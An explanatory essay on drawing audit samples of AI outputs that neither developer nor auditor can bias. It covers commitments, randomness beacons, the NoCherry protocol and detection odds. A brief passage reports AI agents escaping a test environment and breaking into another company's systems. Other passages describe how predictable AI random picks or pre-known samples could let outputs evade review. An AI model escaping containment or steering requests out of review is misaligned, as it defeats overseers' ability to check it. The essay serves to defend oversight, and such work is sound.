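# Drawing a random audit sample of AI outputs that neither the developer nor the auditor can bias

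## Auditing model outputs by random sample

In an audit by random sample, the auditor judges a large body of records by reading a small part of it, chosen by chance. Election officials check ballots this way, and manufacturers check production lots. The method also suits AI systems, because a company that runs a chatbot may store billions of its replies, and no outside auditor can read more than a small fraction of them. The auditor's conclusions about the unread replies depend on the sample being random. That is hard to prove to anyone who did not watch the draw, since 100 replies picked by hand can look exactly like 100 picked by chance.

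Suppose a developer, the company whose model is under audit, holds a log of 1,000 outputs. Ten of them break the rule the audit is checking, for example by giving a user dangerous instructions or a stranger's private data. The auditor, an outside party, has time to read 100. A random sample of 100 will contain one of the ten on average, but about 35% of the time it will contain none. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives this figure for a sample of this size. If the developer picks the sample instead, it can hand over any 100 of the 990 clean outputs, and the auditor will see none of the ten.

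### What each side might want from the 100

The developer would like the bad outputs to go unseen, and it does not need full control of the sample to hide them. A fair sample of 100 outputs contains only about one bad output, so a developer who could swap two or three entries would usually be able to remove every bad one. Knowing the sample in advance would be just as effective, because a developer who learned on Monday which outputs the auditor will read on Friday could rewrite those and leave the others alone.

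An auditor free to choose which outputs to examine could pick commercially sensitive ones, such as those the model wrote for a large customer about an unannounced product, and learn things unrelated to the audit. An auditor might also want a scandal, or the developer's next contract, and bias the sample to suit. Even if the auditor is scrupulous, a developer embarrassed by the findings can complain that the auditor went looking for trouble. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a project on public randomness. The goals stated in NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* include preventing auditors from biasing selections "(or being accused of it)" and preventing the people under audit from knowing the selections in advance.

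In a New York copyright lawsuit, the parties have fought for more than a year over which AI outputs the other side gets to read, a dispute that could also arise in an audit. News publishers, including The New York Times, are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and want to know how often the chatbot reproduces their articles. They asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search them and hand over only those that involved the publishers. A magistrate judge rejected the proposal, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

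The parties then disputed the sample itself. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the chosen logs, more than a million because it had gone on deleting conversations and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They also allege that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had drawn on online material in real time, including the publishers' articles. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", as MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* presents the company's resistance to the demand as a defence of its users' privacy, and a developer can have respectable reasons for keeping logs from an inspector. But an outsider cannot tell from the 20 million logs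 alone whether OpenAI had innocent reasons for the replacements.

When one party chooses an audit sample, the public has to trust that party. Karamuk and colleagues observe that if the data holder draws the sample, nobody else can confirm that the draw was random. If a single auditor draws it, everyone else has to trust that auditor not to collude or make a mistake. Having an outside specialist generate the random numbers only shifts that trust to the specialist. Verdict cites the Hot Lotto lottery fraud, which centred on a lottery organisation's own director of information security, as the most infamous abuse of a single source of randomness.

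### Terms

To keep either side from choosing the sample, the developer and the auditor can first agree on a rule that turns a random number into a list of 100 outputs, and then obtain the number in a way that neither controls.

The *population* is the complete set of outputs from which the sample is drawn, here the 1,000 logged outputs, numbered 1 to 1,000. The *seed* is the random number that the parties feed into the rule. A simple rule would be to shuffle the numbers 1 to 1,000 by a published procedure whose only random input is the seed, and then read the outputs that match the first 100 numbers. Anyone who applies the rule to the same seed gets the same 100 outputs. The rule has to be exact. Brandão (2021) points out in *Randomness Beacon Applications* that public auditability requires a precisely specified deterministic process as well as randomness. If the parties didn't specify how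 to number the outputs, for instance, the developer could wait for the seed and then number them so that the sample contained the outputs it preferred.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. Changing a comma in output 417 gives it a completely different hash.

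A *commitment* is a published value that fixes a secret or a file without showing it. A plain hash almost does this job, but it fails when the content is easy to guess. Suppose output 417 consists of the single word "yes". Anyone who sees its hash can hash "yes" and "no" and compare. The developer therefore joins the output to a *salt*, a long random string that it keeps to itself for the time being, and publishes the hash of the two together. Karamuk and colleagues give every item its own salt of 32 bytes. A *salted commitment* of this kind is hiding, in the cryptographers' word, because outsiders cannot work out the content from it. It is also binding, because the developer cannot later produce some other content that fits. (A party who commits to a long random number can do without the salt, according to Choi, Manoj and Bonneau (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for producing public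 randomness. There are too many candidates to try.)

The *reveal* is the later publication of the committed data. The developer publishes output 417 with its salt, and the auditor or anyone else can hash the two together and compare the result with the value published earlier.

A *randomness beacon* is a service or protocol that publishes fresh random values anyone can verify. NIST runs a prototype that posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each block carries a sequence number, a time stamp, a signature and the hash of the previous block, so even the operator would have trouble altering an old value unnoticed.

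### What a seed has to satisfy

Nobody should be able to predict the seed before a set moment. This is *unpredictability*, and in an audit the moment has to come after the developer has fixed the population, since digital records are easy to change once their holder knows which ones the auditor will open. The definition that Choi and colleagues use is stricter than it may sound. It rules out more than guessing the whole number. Take a seed Ω of ℓ bits, and let an attacker name in advance any set Y of values that the seed might take. Then

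Pr[Ω ∈ Y] ≤ |Y| / 2^ℓ + ε

where |Y| is the number of values in the set and ε is an amount too small to be of any use. The attacker cannot beat blind chance at foreseeing any property of the seed, not even its first bit. In the running case the property that matters is whether the resulting sample misses all ten bad outputs. About 35% of possible seeds have it. Until the set moment, the developer should know that percentage and nothing more.

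The draw should also be *unbiasable*, meaning that nobody can shift the seed. A party's *bias* is the amount by which it can move the probability of an outcome away from the intended value, so a developer who could raise the 35% to 50% would have a bias of 15 percentage points. Choi and colleagues define unbiasability by comparing two runs of the same draw, one in which every participant is honest and one in which an attacker controls some of them. The attacker plans a strategy beforehand and then sees a single seed. The draw is unbiasable if the attacker cannot identify which run produced that seed noticeably better than by guessing.

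A seed can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Nobody can change last week's lottery numbers, but they are useless as a seed because the developer has already seen them. If the auditor privately thinks up a number on the day of the draw, the developer won't know it in advance, but the auditor could have chosen any number.

A draw also needs *availability*, which much of the literature calls liveness, meaning that no party can prevent the seed from appearing. A developer who can halt the draw can escape the audit. If a party learns the seed before deciding whether to halt, as the last one to reveal a secret does, it can also influence the result by halting only when it dislikes the seed. Raikwar and Gligoroski (2022), in *SoK*, another survey, list availability separately from public verifiability, which means that any third party can check the value. Choi and colleagues treat availability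 as part of unbiasability, because an honest run always yields a seed, so an attacker who can cause a run to yield none has already made a detectable difference. Separating availability from unbiasability is still useful for audits, because everyone notices when a draw produces no seed, while a biased seed looks like any other.

### From Blum's telephone call to distributed beacons

People have drawn lots in public since at least about 3000 BCE, the date of the earliest known dice. Doing so between parties who are not in the same room is a newer problem. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) poses it with Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice tells him over the phone that he has lost, he cannot check whether she is telling the truth.

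In the simplest version of Blum's solution, Alice picks a whole number x, applies a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and sends Bob the result as a commitment. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then reveals x, and Bob checks that the function turns it into the value she sent first. The coin comes up heads if Bob guessed right and tails if he guessed wrong.

Blum was not sure that any function completely hides whether x is even, so the full protocol uses arithmetic with large numbers. Bob chooses two large primes and sends Alice their product n. Alice squares her x, divides by n and sends Bob the remainder. Several numbers have squares that leave this remainder. Half of these numbers have a Jacobi symbol of +1 and half have −1, and the symbol is quick to compute for a known number. Bob has to guess the symbol of Alice's number, and the remainder doesn't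 help him. Alice could switch to a number with the opposite symbol only if she could factor n.

Blum intended the protocol for any situation in which one of two adversaries must choose at random but would benefit from not doing so. A developer under audit fits this description well. Blum also anticipated, in a footnote, that a party who dislikes the result might quit the protocol.

In *Transaction protection by beacons* (1983), Michael Rabin instead proposed taking random numbers from a beacon that emits integers. He wanted to use it for signing contracts, exchanging confidential information and sending certified mail electronically, which are provably impossible without a trusted intermediary. The beacon makes these transactions possible with only a small probability that one participant cheats the other. Unlike the coin that Alice and Bob have to generate together, the beacon's numbers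 come from outside, and everyone receives the same ones.

Audits influenced NIST's beacon project from the start. The cryptographer Ron Rivest told the institute that a public source of randomness could be valuable for auditing voting machines. Users of a beacon with one operator have to trust that operator, so researchers have since designed distributed beacons, in which several organisations produce each value together. One of them, drand, launched in 2019. According to *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, a talk by Bonneau (2025), drand had 20 nodes in March 2025, run by academics and companies, and 11 of them had to sign for a value to appear. The talk lists randomized audits among the uses of such beacons. Karamuk and colleagues pick samples from private datasets using a drand network that emits a value every three seconds.

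A developer and an auditor who want to draw their 100 outputs today can take the seed from a beacon or make it themselves, as Alice and Bob do. To make it, each commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and they compute the seed from the two. This requires no outsider, but one of them has to reveal last. If the developer reveals last, can it steer the audit towards a sample with no bad outputs, and what would prevent that?

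The parties setting up such an audit first decide who supplies the randomness. The developer then fixes the 1,000 outputs before any seed exists. After that, the two sides commit to their secrets and then reveal them. If one side doesn't reveal its secret, they need to know how much two parties can do on their own. Beyond that limit, they can use trustees who hold encrypted shares of the secrets, a beacon whose operators sign jointly, or penalties, deliberate delays and a chosen order of reveals.

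## Deciding who supplies the randomness

The seed that decides which 100 outputs the auditor reads could come from the developer, the auditor, or an AI system instructed to choose at random. The parties could also take it from a public event such as a lottery, or generate it together. These options differ in who can steer the sample and who can check the draw afterward.

### Leaving it to the developer

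None of the audit designs described below leaves the draw to the audited party. If one did, that party would control the sample and nobody could check the draw.

A developer can gain much the same advantage by learning early what the auditor will test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studied audits in which a company proves that its model meets a standard without showing the model to anyone. It found that a company that sees the test data before finalizing its model can pass with over 99% accuracy, using a model that gets less than 30% right on fresh data of the same kind. Of the nine published schemes examined, six were at least partly vulnerable, and most either did not state when the company sees the test data or assumed the company was honest.

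Little public information exists about who chooses the sample in real reviews of leading AI developers. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only outside investigation of the incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that they and the company had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Goyal and colleagues do not mention who chose the records the researchers read, or whether anyone drew them at random, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether the three saw a fair cross-section of the evidence or a selection that suited the company.

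### Leaving it to the auditor

The obvious remedy is to let the auditor choose, once the developer can no longer change anything. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, describe a simple version. Here the party under audit is the owner of a private benchmark, a set of test questions that the owner keeps secret so that language models cannot train on them. An auditor wants to know whether the questions are any good. The owner publishes a commitment to every question and its answer, the auditor picks κ positions at random, and the owner opens the commitments at those positions. If fewer than α percent of the items are good, the chance that all κ picks look good is at most about

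(α/100)^κ

With α = 95 and κ = 100 this comes to 0.006, so an auditor who finds 100 good items in a row can be fairly sure that at least 95% of the benchmark is sound. In the running case 99% of the outputs are clean, and 0.99^100 is 0.37, close to the 35% chance that the sample misses all ten bad ones. (The small difference arises because the formula treats the picks as independent, while the auditor in the running case never picks the same output twice.)

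The commitments stop the benchmark owner from replacing a bad question that the auditor happens to pick. Rajore and colleagues also give a version without commitments, but only for an owner the auditor already believes is honest. Even with commitments, an owner could show the auditor a good benchmark and then test models on a poor one. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues give the model owners the same commitment and have the benchmark owner prove that the later tests used the committed questions.

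Luck and colleagues propose a similar order for auditing a model. The company commits to the model, the auditor then draws n test cases, and the company supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is that the committed model does well enough on those cases. Suppose the standard is an error rate of at most t, and the auditor passes any model whose measured error rate is at most t + δ. The chance of failing a model that meets the standard is then at most

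2e^(−2nδ²)

and so is the chance of passing a model whose true error rate exceeds t + 2δ. With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.02, both chances are below 0.001. The auditor can therefore tell a model that meets the standard from one that misses it by more than four percentage points.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to catch a company that sells access to one model but secretly runs a cheaper one, or that bills for more text than the model produced. The company first publishes a hash of the model it says it is running. With each reply, it sends a commitment to some of the internal numbers the model used to generate it. The auditor poses as a customer and sends random queries that look like any other customer's. The auditor identifies itself only after the reply arrives, then demands a proof that the reply came from the promised model. The company can't recognise the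 auditor's queries in advance, so it can't behave honestly only for those.

Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the reply itself, so proving every reply is out of the question. The number of queries the auditor needs is

N = log η / log(1 − αd)

where α is the share of requests on which the company cheats, d is the chance that one audit exposes a cheating reply, and η is the chance of escape that the auditor will tolerate. In their worked example the company cheats on 10% of requests, an audit exposes a cheating reply only 1% of the time, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing the fraud altogether. About 3,000 queries are enough, whether the company serves a million requests a day or a billion. The 1% is cautious. In the experiments, an audit exposed at least 1.3% of the replies that the company had computed at lower numerical precision than it advertised, and more than 40%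 of those from a smaller substitute model.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft by Cankaya, also has the auditor choose the sample, but in a much more hostile setting, where rival states check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Small devices on a data centre's network cables hash all the traffic. The verifier, who acts as the auditor, receives only the hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the data. At any later time, the verifier can name a random subset of the hashes. The owner must then put the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside its own facility. This environment repeats the computation, checks it against the agreed rules and releases a very short result. The owner fails the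 check if the data is missing or doesn't match its hash.

In each of these designs, the party under audit finishes its part before it learns what the auditor will examine, so it cannot steer the sample, but the auditor still can. Suppose the auditor of the 1,000 outputs announces a list of 100 numbers. The commitments let everyone verify that the developer opened those 100 outputs and altered none of them, but they don't show how the auditor chose the list.

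Guo and colleagues assume that the auditor always behaves honestly. Luck and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the protocol but may try to learn secrets from it. Cankaya plans for a malicious verifier, mainly by limiting what it can learn from each check. The hashes reveal nothing about the traffic behind them, so at first the verifier chooses what to check without knowing what it contains. Cankaya suggests that the data centre's owner could label what each stretch of traffic contains, which would let the verifier ask more useful questions but also let it search for particular things.

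Commitments do not stop an auditor from favoring the developer. The developer can privately tell the auditor which outputs are harmless, the auditor can request those, and the published record will still look normal.

An auditor that can't prove its draw was random may come under suspicion even if it did nothing wrong. The IRS, the US tax authority, selected both James Comey and Andrew McCabe, former leaders of the FBI, for a type of intensive audit that is supposed to be random. The odds for any one taxpayer were roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 30,000. The New York Times raised the possibility of political influence, since the Trump administration had investigated both men. *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, attributes the problem to the secrecy of the process, which gives outsiders no reason to be confident that the selection was random.

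### Asking an AI system to pick

A company that already uses AI agents to process its records might tell one of them to send a random 1% to a human reviewer. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tried this with four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model handled 1,008 made-up customer requests under a policy of selecting about 1% at random, regardless of content. A fair draw would have picked about ten.

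OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol picked nine, and the other models picked four, two and none. An auditor who checked only the rate in this first batch would have found nothing wrong with GPT-6 Sol's picks, but they were largely predictable from information attached to the requests. In a second batch of 1,008, GPT-6 Sol picked 17, and someone who knew how it chose could again have predicted nearly all of them. A sender with that knowledge, and with control over the information the model relied on, could have kept a request out of review. Ezaki and colleagues present this as an implication of their results and did not test it against senders actively trying to avoid review.

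An outsider would also have trouble checking such a draw by running the model again, because the answers can vary too much to reproduce a sample exactly. In another task in the same study, the researchers repeatedly gave models the same prompts, asking them to decide whether to take part in a group activity. In four of the set-ups, the answers agreed 78% to 92% of the time. Independent random choices would agree about 50% of the time, so these answers were also too regular to count as random.

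The models did much better when the researchers attached a random number to each request. All four picked the six requests whose number fell below the 1% mark, and they followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Six is a small number for judging how reliably a model would pick rare cases in practice. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that trusted code should generate the randomness and give the model a new number for each decision. The sample then depends on whoever runs that code, so even when an AI system picks the sample, someone must still decide who supplies the number.

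### Dice, lotteries and share prices

The parties can also take the seed from an event that neither of them controls. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, selects volunteers for its nominating committee this way, using the procedure in RFC 3797. Educated Guesswork explains that the seed can come from lottery results or the last digits of share prices. Before the event, the organisers publish the list of names in a fixed order, the source of the seed, and the rule that turns the seed into a selection. Afterwards, anyone can repeat the calculation.

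The parties must settle all of this, including any corrections to the list, before the lottery takes place. Suppose an employee of the developer notices on Monday that the published list contains output 417 twice. If the parties will still accept corrections after Friday's draw, the employee can wait to see the sample and report the mistake only if the sample is unfavourable, which would give the developer a second draw through a correction that looks honest.

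A developer or an auditor would have to rig the lottery to bias a sample drawn this way. That is much harder than choosing 100 numbers, though insiders have done it, as in the Hot Lotto fraud. A well-publicised result is also easy to look up years later. But the parties have to trust an institution that has no obligation to them and wait for it to hold its draw.

Rolling dice removes the need to rely on an outside institution for randomness. *The Role of Dice in Election Audits*, by Cordero, Wagner and Dill, sets out procedures for doing this. The method suits an election office, where members of the public can watch the rolls. People who weren't in the room have to rely on the witnesses or a recording, so a developer and an auditor in different cities have the same problem as Blum's divorced couple, who can't see each other's coin tosses.

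A public draw also helps when several auditors want to examine the same model. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider a model owner who wants to certify a claim such as "2% of replies are harmful". The test prompts come from a public program that turns random numbers into prompts. If the seed is a lottery result or a randomness beacon value that appears after the owner has fixed the model, everyone can generate the same set of prompts. The owner runs the model on the whole set once, and each auditor rechecks a small part of the work. The protocol makes it unlikely that a substantially false claim will pass.

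The set needs at least

m = 8 ln(2k/δ) / g²

prompts. Here k is the number of claims, and g is the gap between an inaccuracy the auditors should accept and one they should reject. The remaining symbol, δ, is the tolerated chance that the public set gives a misleading picture of any of the claims. With g and δ both at 0.05, one claim requires about 11,800 prompts and ten claims require about 19,200, so the additional nine are cheap. An individual auditor's work grows only in proportion to 1/g, while the owner's grows with 1/g². Couteau and colleagues point out that independent audits would each have to bear the full cost.

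The scheme uses synthetic prompts, so its result carries over to real users only if the program imitates them well, which the protocol does not test. For data from real use, each auditor has to gather fresh samples, unless everyone is willing to trust a single auditor to collect and publish them. Couteau and colleagues consider trusting a single auditor much less reasonable than trusting a beacon. Their guarantee also does not cover an owner who can still change the model after seeing the prompts. Luck and colleagues address this problem by having the company commit to the model first.

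A log of 1,000 stored outputs is easier to sample in one respect, because the complete list already exists and a public random number can select from it directly, as in Karamuk and colleagues' use of drand.

### Producing the seed together

The last option is for the developer and the auditor to each commit to a number and then reveal both, which together determine the seed. If they announced their numbers in turn without committing first, whoever went second could try different numbers until one produced a sample they liked. With commitments, Educated Guesswork explains, the seed is random as long as at least one of them picked its number at random and didn't leak it before the other had committed.

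*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing whether a model treats groups of people fairly. The system produces its test data by coin tossing, the cryptographers' name for protocols like Blum's, which it combines with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. It is designed to generate the data transparently, so that a dishonest party cannot manipulate it, and to complete the audit before the model has any users. For 10,000 test samples and a model made of 100 small decision trees, the company needs 42 seconds to generate the proof and the auditor needs two seconds to check it.

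Joint generation deals with the weakness of the auditor-only designs, since neither side can choose the sample alone. It also leaves a record that anyone can check, but the record does not rule out collusion. The developer and the auditor can secretly test a few thousand pairs of numbers beforehand, then publish commitments to a pair that produces a harmless sample. The public therefore still has to trust that at least one of them acted independently, which is unnecessary when the randomness comes from a lottery result.

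The other weakness is that the last participant to reveal may refuse to. Educated Guesswork acknowledges the problem and suggests relying on a few parties with reputations to protect, such as the US government and some of the big accounting firms. That may be enough for selecting taxpayers, where an accounting firm has little to gain from any particular sample. A developer has a much stronger motive to withhold its reveal if its log contains ten outputs that could make it lose a contract, and it could blame the missing reveal on a technical fault.

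### When joint generation is worth its cost

If the developer and everyone who will read the report trust the auditor, joint generation is unnecessary. The developer can commit to the outputs and then let the auditor pick the sample. When the test depends on secrecy, the auditor may have to pick alone. *IMMACULATE* works because the company does not know which queries come from the auditor, so the test would fail if both sides could use a shared seed to work out those queries in advance.

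A public draw is usually the better choice when the auditor's word is not enough and both sides accept the same outside source. It convinces more people because the developer and the auditor can't bias it even if they collude. It is also easier for the two parties, who only need to name the source and the exact draw in advance and make sure the draw happens after the developer has fixed the outputs.

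Joint generation suits the remaining cases, in which the developer and the auditor distrust each other and cannot agree on an outsider, because each party's guarantee rests on its own random number. Cankaya's rival states are an extreme example. Neither will rely even on computer chips that the other has made, and a lottery or beacon based in one of the two countries would presumably be no more acceptable. A commercial developer and its auditor may also want a seed at a time they choose, without depending on a service that could be offline that day. They can combine joint generation with other sources. Educated Guesswork suggests running several methods, joining the results in a fixed order and using the combination as the seed.

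The protocol takes very little computation, since each side only has to produce one random number and one hash. Deciding in advance what happens if one side doesn't reveal its number is harder, because the rule has to ensure that a developer who dislikes the sample gains nothing by withholding its number.

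## Fixing the outputs before the seed exists and drawing the sample

A random seed protects an audit only if the developer can no longer change the outputs by the time the seed appears. Otherwise, the developer could work out which 100 positions the seed selects and put harmless outputs there, biasing the sample even though the draw itself was flawless.

Election audits face the same danger, because someone who knew the seed before the ballots were stacked might arrange them so that the audited ballots supported a false result. Colorado seeds its audits for the whole state with 20 rolls of a ten-sided die at a public ceremony. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) suggests that audits at polling places may be safer with a separate seed, drawn on the spot after workers have stacked the ballots. The list of items to be sampled must also be published early enough for people to object to it. *Publicly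 Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) explains that when the IETF selects its nominations committee, the organisers publish the names of all eligible volunteers in time to settle disputes over who belongs.

Karamuk and colleagues built NoCherry, a protocol to stop cherry-picking, around this order of events. They designed it for private AI benchmarks, but it works for any collection of files, including a log of model outputs. NoCherry takes its random number from the drand beacon, so neither the developer nor the auditor has to generate one. Another source could replace drand if nobody could predict its value before a set time, only one valid value existed, and anyone could check it afterwards.

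### From 1,000 outputs to one signed list

The developer first hashes each output. It then joins that hash to a fresh salt and hashes the two again:

c_i = SHA-256(tag ‖ s_i ‖ h_i)

Here h_i is the hash of output i, s_i is its salt, ‖ means joining end to end, and the tag is a fixed label that distinguishes these hashes from hashes made for other purposes. The 1,000 values c_1 to c_1000 fix every output without revealing any.

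An earlier draft, NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, listed plain hashes without salts, which would have let outsiders confirm their guesses at short replies.

The developer lists the 1,000 values in a file, in a fixed order, and adds the settings for the draw: the sampling rate, the selection method and the beacon that will supply the random number. It signs the file with its private key. The hash of the signed content, h_c, identifies this exact list and settings. If the developer swaps two entries, changes one salt or lowers the sampling rate, it gets a different h_c.

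These steps take very little computing. Karamuk and colleagues salted and committed 100,000 items in 200 milliseconds on a laptop. Storage is a bigger problem, because each item adds about 67 bytes to the list, so a list for a billion replies would fill about 67 gigabytes. The researchers plan a version for large collections that uses a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses a long list into a single hash.

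### Proving when the list existed

A signature does not show when the developer signed. The developer could wait for the random number, try different lists until one gave a harmless sample, and backdate that list. NoCherry therefore requires the developer to send the signed list, but not the outputs, to several servers run by independent organisations. Each server records the arrival time on its own clock and later returns a signed receipt.

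The auditor decides in advance which servers' receipts it will demand. If at least one of those servers reports the time honestly, a developer with a late list cannot collect all the receipts, even if every other server colludes with it. If all the required servers are dishonest, they can backdate the list, and checking the receipts will not reveal it. Karamuk and colleagues suggest two future defences. The developer could sign the latest beacon value along with the list, which would prove that it signed after that value came out, and an outside timestamping service could confirm that the list existed before the draw.

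Using several servers creates a new problem because drand publishes a value every three seconds and the list doesn't reach every server at the same instant. In an early version, the value each server used depended on when the list arrived. NoCherry's *TODO*, a note in the project's files, records that on 7 February 2026 two live servers registered a list at 16:02:32 and a third registered it two seconds later, after drand had published a new value. The third server therefore used a different value to select the sample. A developer could then choose which of two valid samples to publish.

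The published protocol solves this with an *anchor*. Beacon values come in numbered rounds. Before signing, the developer writes the number of the current round, a, into the list, and every server must draw the sample with the value from round a + 2. A server accepts the list only if

T(a) ≤ t + 1 second

T(a + 2) > t + 1 second

where T(r) is the scheduled time of round r and t is the time on the server's clock when the list arrives. The first condition rejects anchors from the future, which would only keep the server waiting. The second ensures that the value that will pick the sample is not out yet, with a second to spare in case the server's clock is slow.

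Suppose round a comes out at 12:00:00. Round a + 2 will follow at 12:00:06, so servers accept the list until 12:00:05. A developer who signs at 12:00:00 has five seconds to reach all the servers, and one who signs just before 12:00:03 has about two seconds. A server that receives the list too late must reject it and may not use a later round instead.

The February note had proposed round a + 1 and listed nine seconds as the maximum age of an anchor. Under those settings, a developer could have seen the value of round a + 1 and still registered in time. The second condition of the published rule prevents this.

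Karamuk and colleagues tested the protocol with and without the anchor, using live drand values and three servers on a local testbed. They delayed delivery to some servers. Without the anchor, a gap of 1.5 seconds between the first and last server split the list across two rounds in 30 of 60 trials, and a gap of three seconds split it in all 60. Across all the gaps they tried, the list split in 211 trials, and in 208 of those the two rounds produced different samples.

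They then ran 630 trials with the anchor, sending one list to three servers each time. The servers accepted 807 of the 1,890 submissions. All 807 used round a + 2, and no two servers that accepted the same list disagreed.

Many of the rejections occurred because the researchers deliberately waited one to six seconds after choosing the anchor in 420 of the trials. In the other 210, the result depended on how the developer's software found the current round. When it used the round that a public relay listed as the latest, which was often out of date, the servers accepted 70% of submissions. When it also calculated the round from its own clock and used the later of the two, they accepted 97%. But an audit needs a receipt from every required server, and the clock-based method obtained all of them in 126 of 140 trials, or 90%. In every trial where it failed, the researchers had set the gap between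 servers to 2.5 seconds or more.

The rule itself ensures that the servers agree, so the tests mainly confirm that the software applies it correctly. They are weaker evidence of how often a real developer would get all its receipts, because the researchers did not measure delays over long distances or clocks that drift apart.

### Turning the beacon value into a sample

Once round a + 2 is out, anyone with the list can compute the sample. NoCherry combines the beacon value, ρ, with the hash of the list, using a keyed hash function called HMAC:

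seed = HMAC_ρ(tag ‖ h_c)

In *batch mode*, the seed generates the random numbers for a shuffle that stops once 100 places are full. The first number determines which of the 1,000 entries is swapped into first place, the second determines which of the remaining 999 goes into second place, and so on. Each remaining entry must have exactly the same chance of being picked. The earlier draft divided a 64-bit random number by the number of remaining entries and used the remainder, which very slightly favours some positions unless the number of remaining entries divides 2^64 exactly. The current version discards the few random numbers that cause the imbalance and draws again.

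*Per-item mode* tests each output separately. HMAC turns the beacon value, h_c and the output's commitment into a 64-bit number, and the output joins the sample if that number falls in the lowest 10% of the range. The sample contains 100 outputs on average, though the exact number varies between draws. This mode suits a developer who registers outputs one at a time as the model produces them.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar rule in a proposed market where strangers rent out their computers to run AI models. The agreement for each job names a future round of public randomness, whose value is published only after the deadline for logging the job's receipt. Anyone can then hash that value with the receipt to see whether the job is due for an audit. This prevents the market's operator from secretly auditing fewer jobs than it promised or singling out particular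 workers.

### Opening the sample

Each server's receipt contains the list, the registration time, the beacon value and the resulting sample. The developer publishes a signed statement with the salt and hash of each selected output, and supplies the outputs. It can also reveal other outputs, but it must label them separately so that it cannot pass off hand-picked outputs as part of the random sample.

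The auditor, or anyone else who has the files, then confirms nine things:

1. The developer's signature on the list is valid, and hashing the signed content gives h_c.
2. The server's signature on the receipt is valid.
3. The beacon value is authentic.
4. The sample comes from round a + 2, and the server registered the list before that round.
5. Running the selection again gives the same 100 outputs.
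6. The developer's signature on its opening statement is valid.
7. Every opened output was on the list, its salt and hash reproduce the listed value, and only outputs that the beacon picked carry the label "selected".
8. The data of each opened output matches its hash.
9. All 100 selected outputs are there.

None of these checks requires contact with a server, so the evidence remains usable after the servers have shut down.

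The ninth check matters most when the draw goes badly for the developer. Suppose the draw picks output 417, one of the ten bad ones, and the developer reports that the file is corrupted. NoCherry cannot force the file open. Karamuk and colleagues advise the auditor to count an unopened output as a failure, so the developer gains nothing by losing it. A related US auditing standard covers selected items whose paperwork is missing. Under *AU350 25*, an archived paragraph from the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of listed companies, the auditor considers whether the conclusion would change if those items were misstated. In the New York Times case, by contrast, the publishers allege that OpenAI replaced missing conversations with others, which would leave no sign of the loss in the sample itself.

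### What a sample of 100 catches

In batch mode, the detection probability is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where n is the number of outputs on the list, k is the number of bad ones, m is the size of the sample, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that avoid every bad output. In the running case it equals

990/1000 × 989/999 × … × 891/901 = 0.347

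because the first pick has 990 clean outputs among 1,000, the second has 989 among the remaining 999, and so on for 100 picks. The sample therefore contains at least one of the ten bad outputs with probability 0.653. Per-item mode has a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the sampling rate. With p = 0.10 and k = 10 it gives 0.651.

Karamuk and colleagues calculate the detection probability in batch mode for several cases:

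| Outputs on the list | Outputs in the sample | 1 bad | 5 bad | 10 bad | 50 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.230 | 0.416 | 0.972 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.416 | 0.670 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.653 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.651 | 0.995 |

At a fixed sampling rate, the chance of drawing at least one bad output depends heavily on how many there are and hardly at all on the length of the list. At a rate of 10%, the sample includes at least one of fifty bad outputs more than 99% of the time, but it includes a lone bad output only 10% of the time. Random sampling is therefore much better at finding a repeated failure than a single serious one. Detection also depends on the auditor recognising a bad output on reading it.

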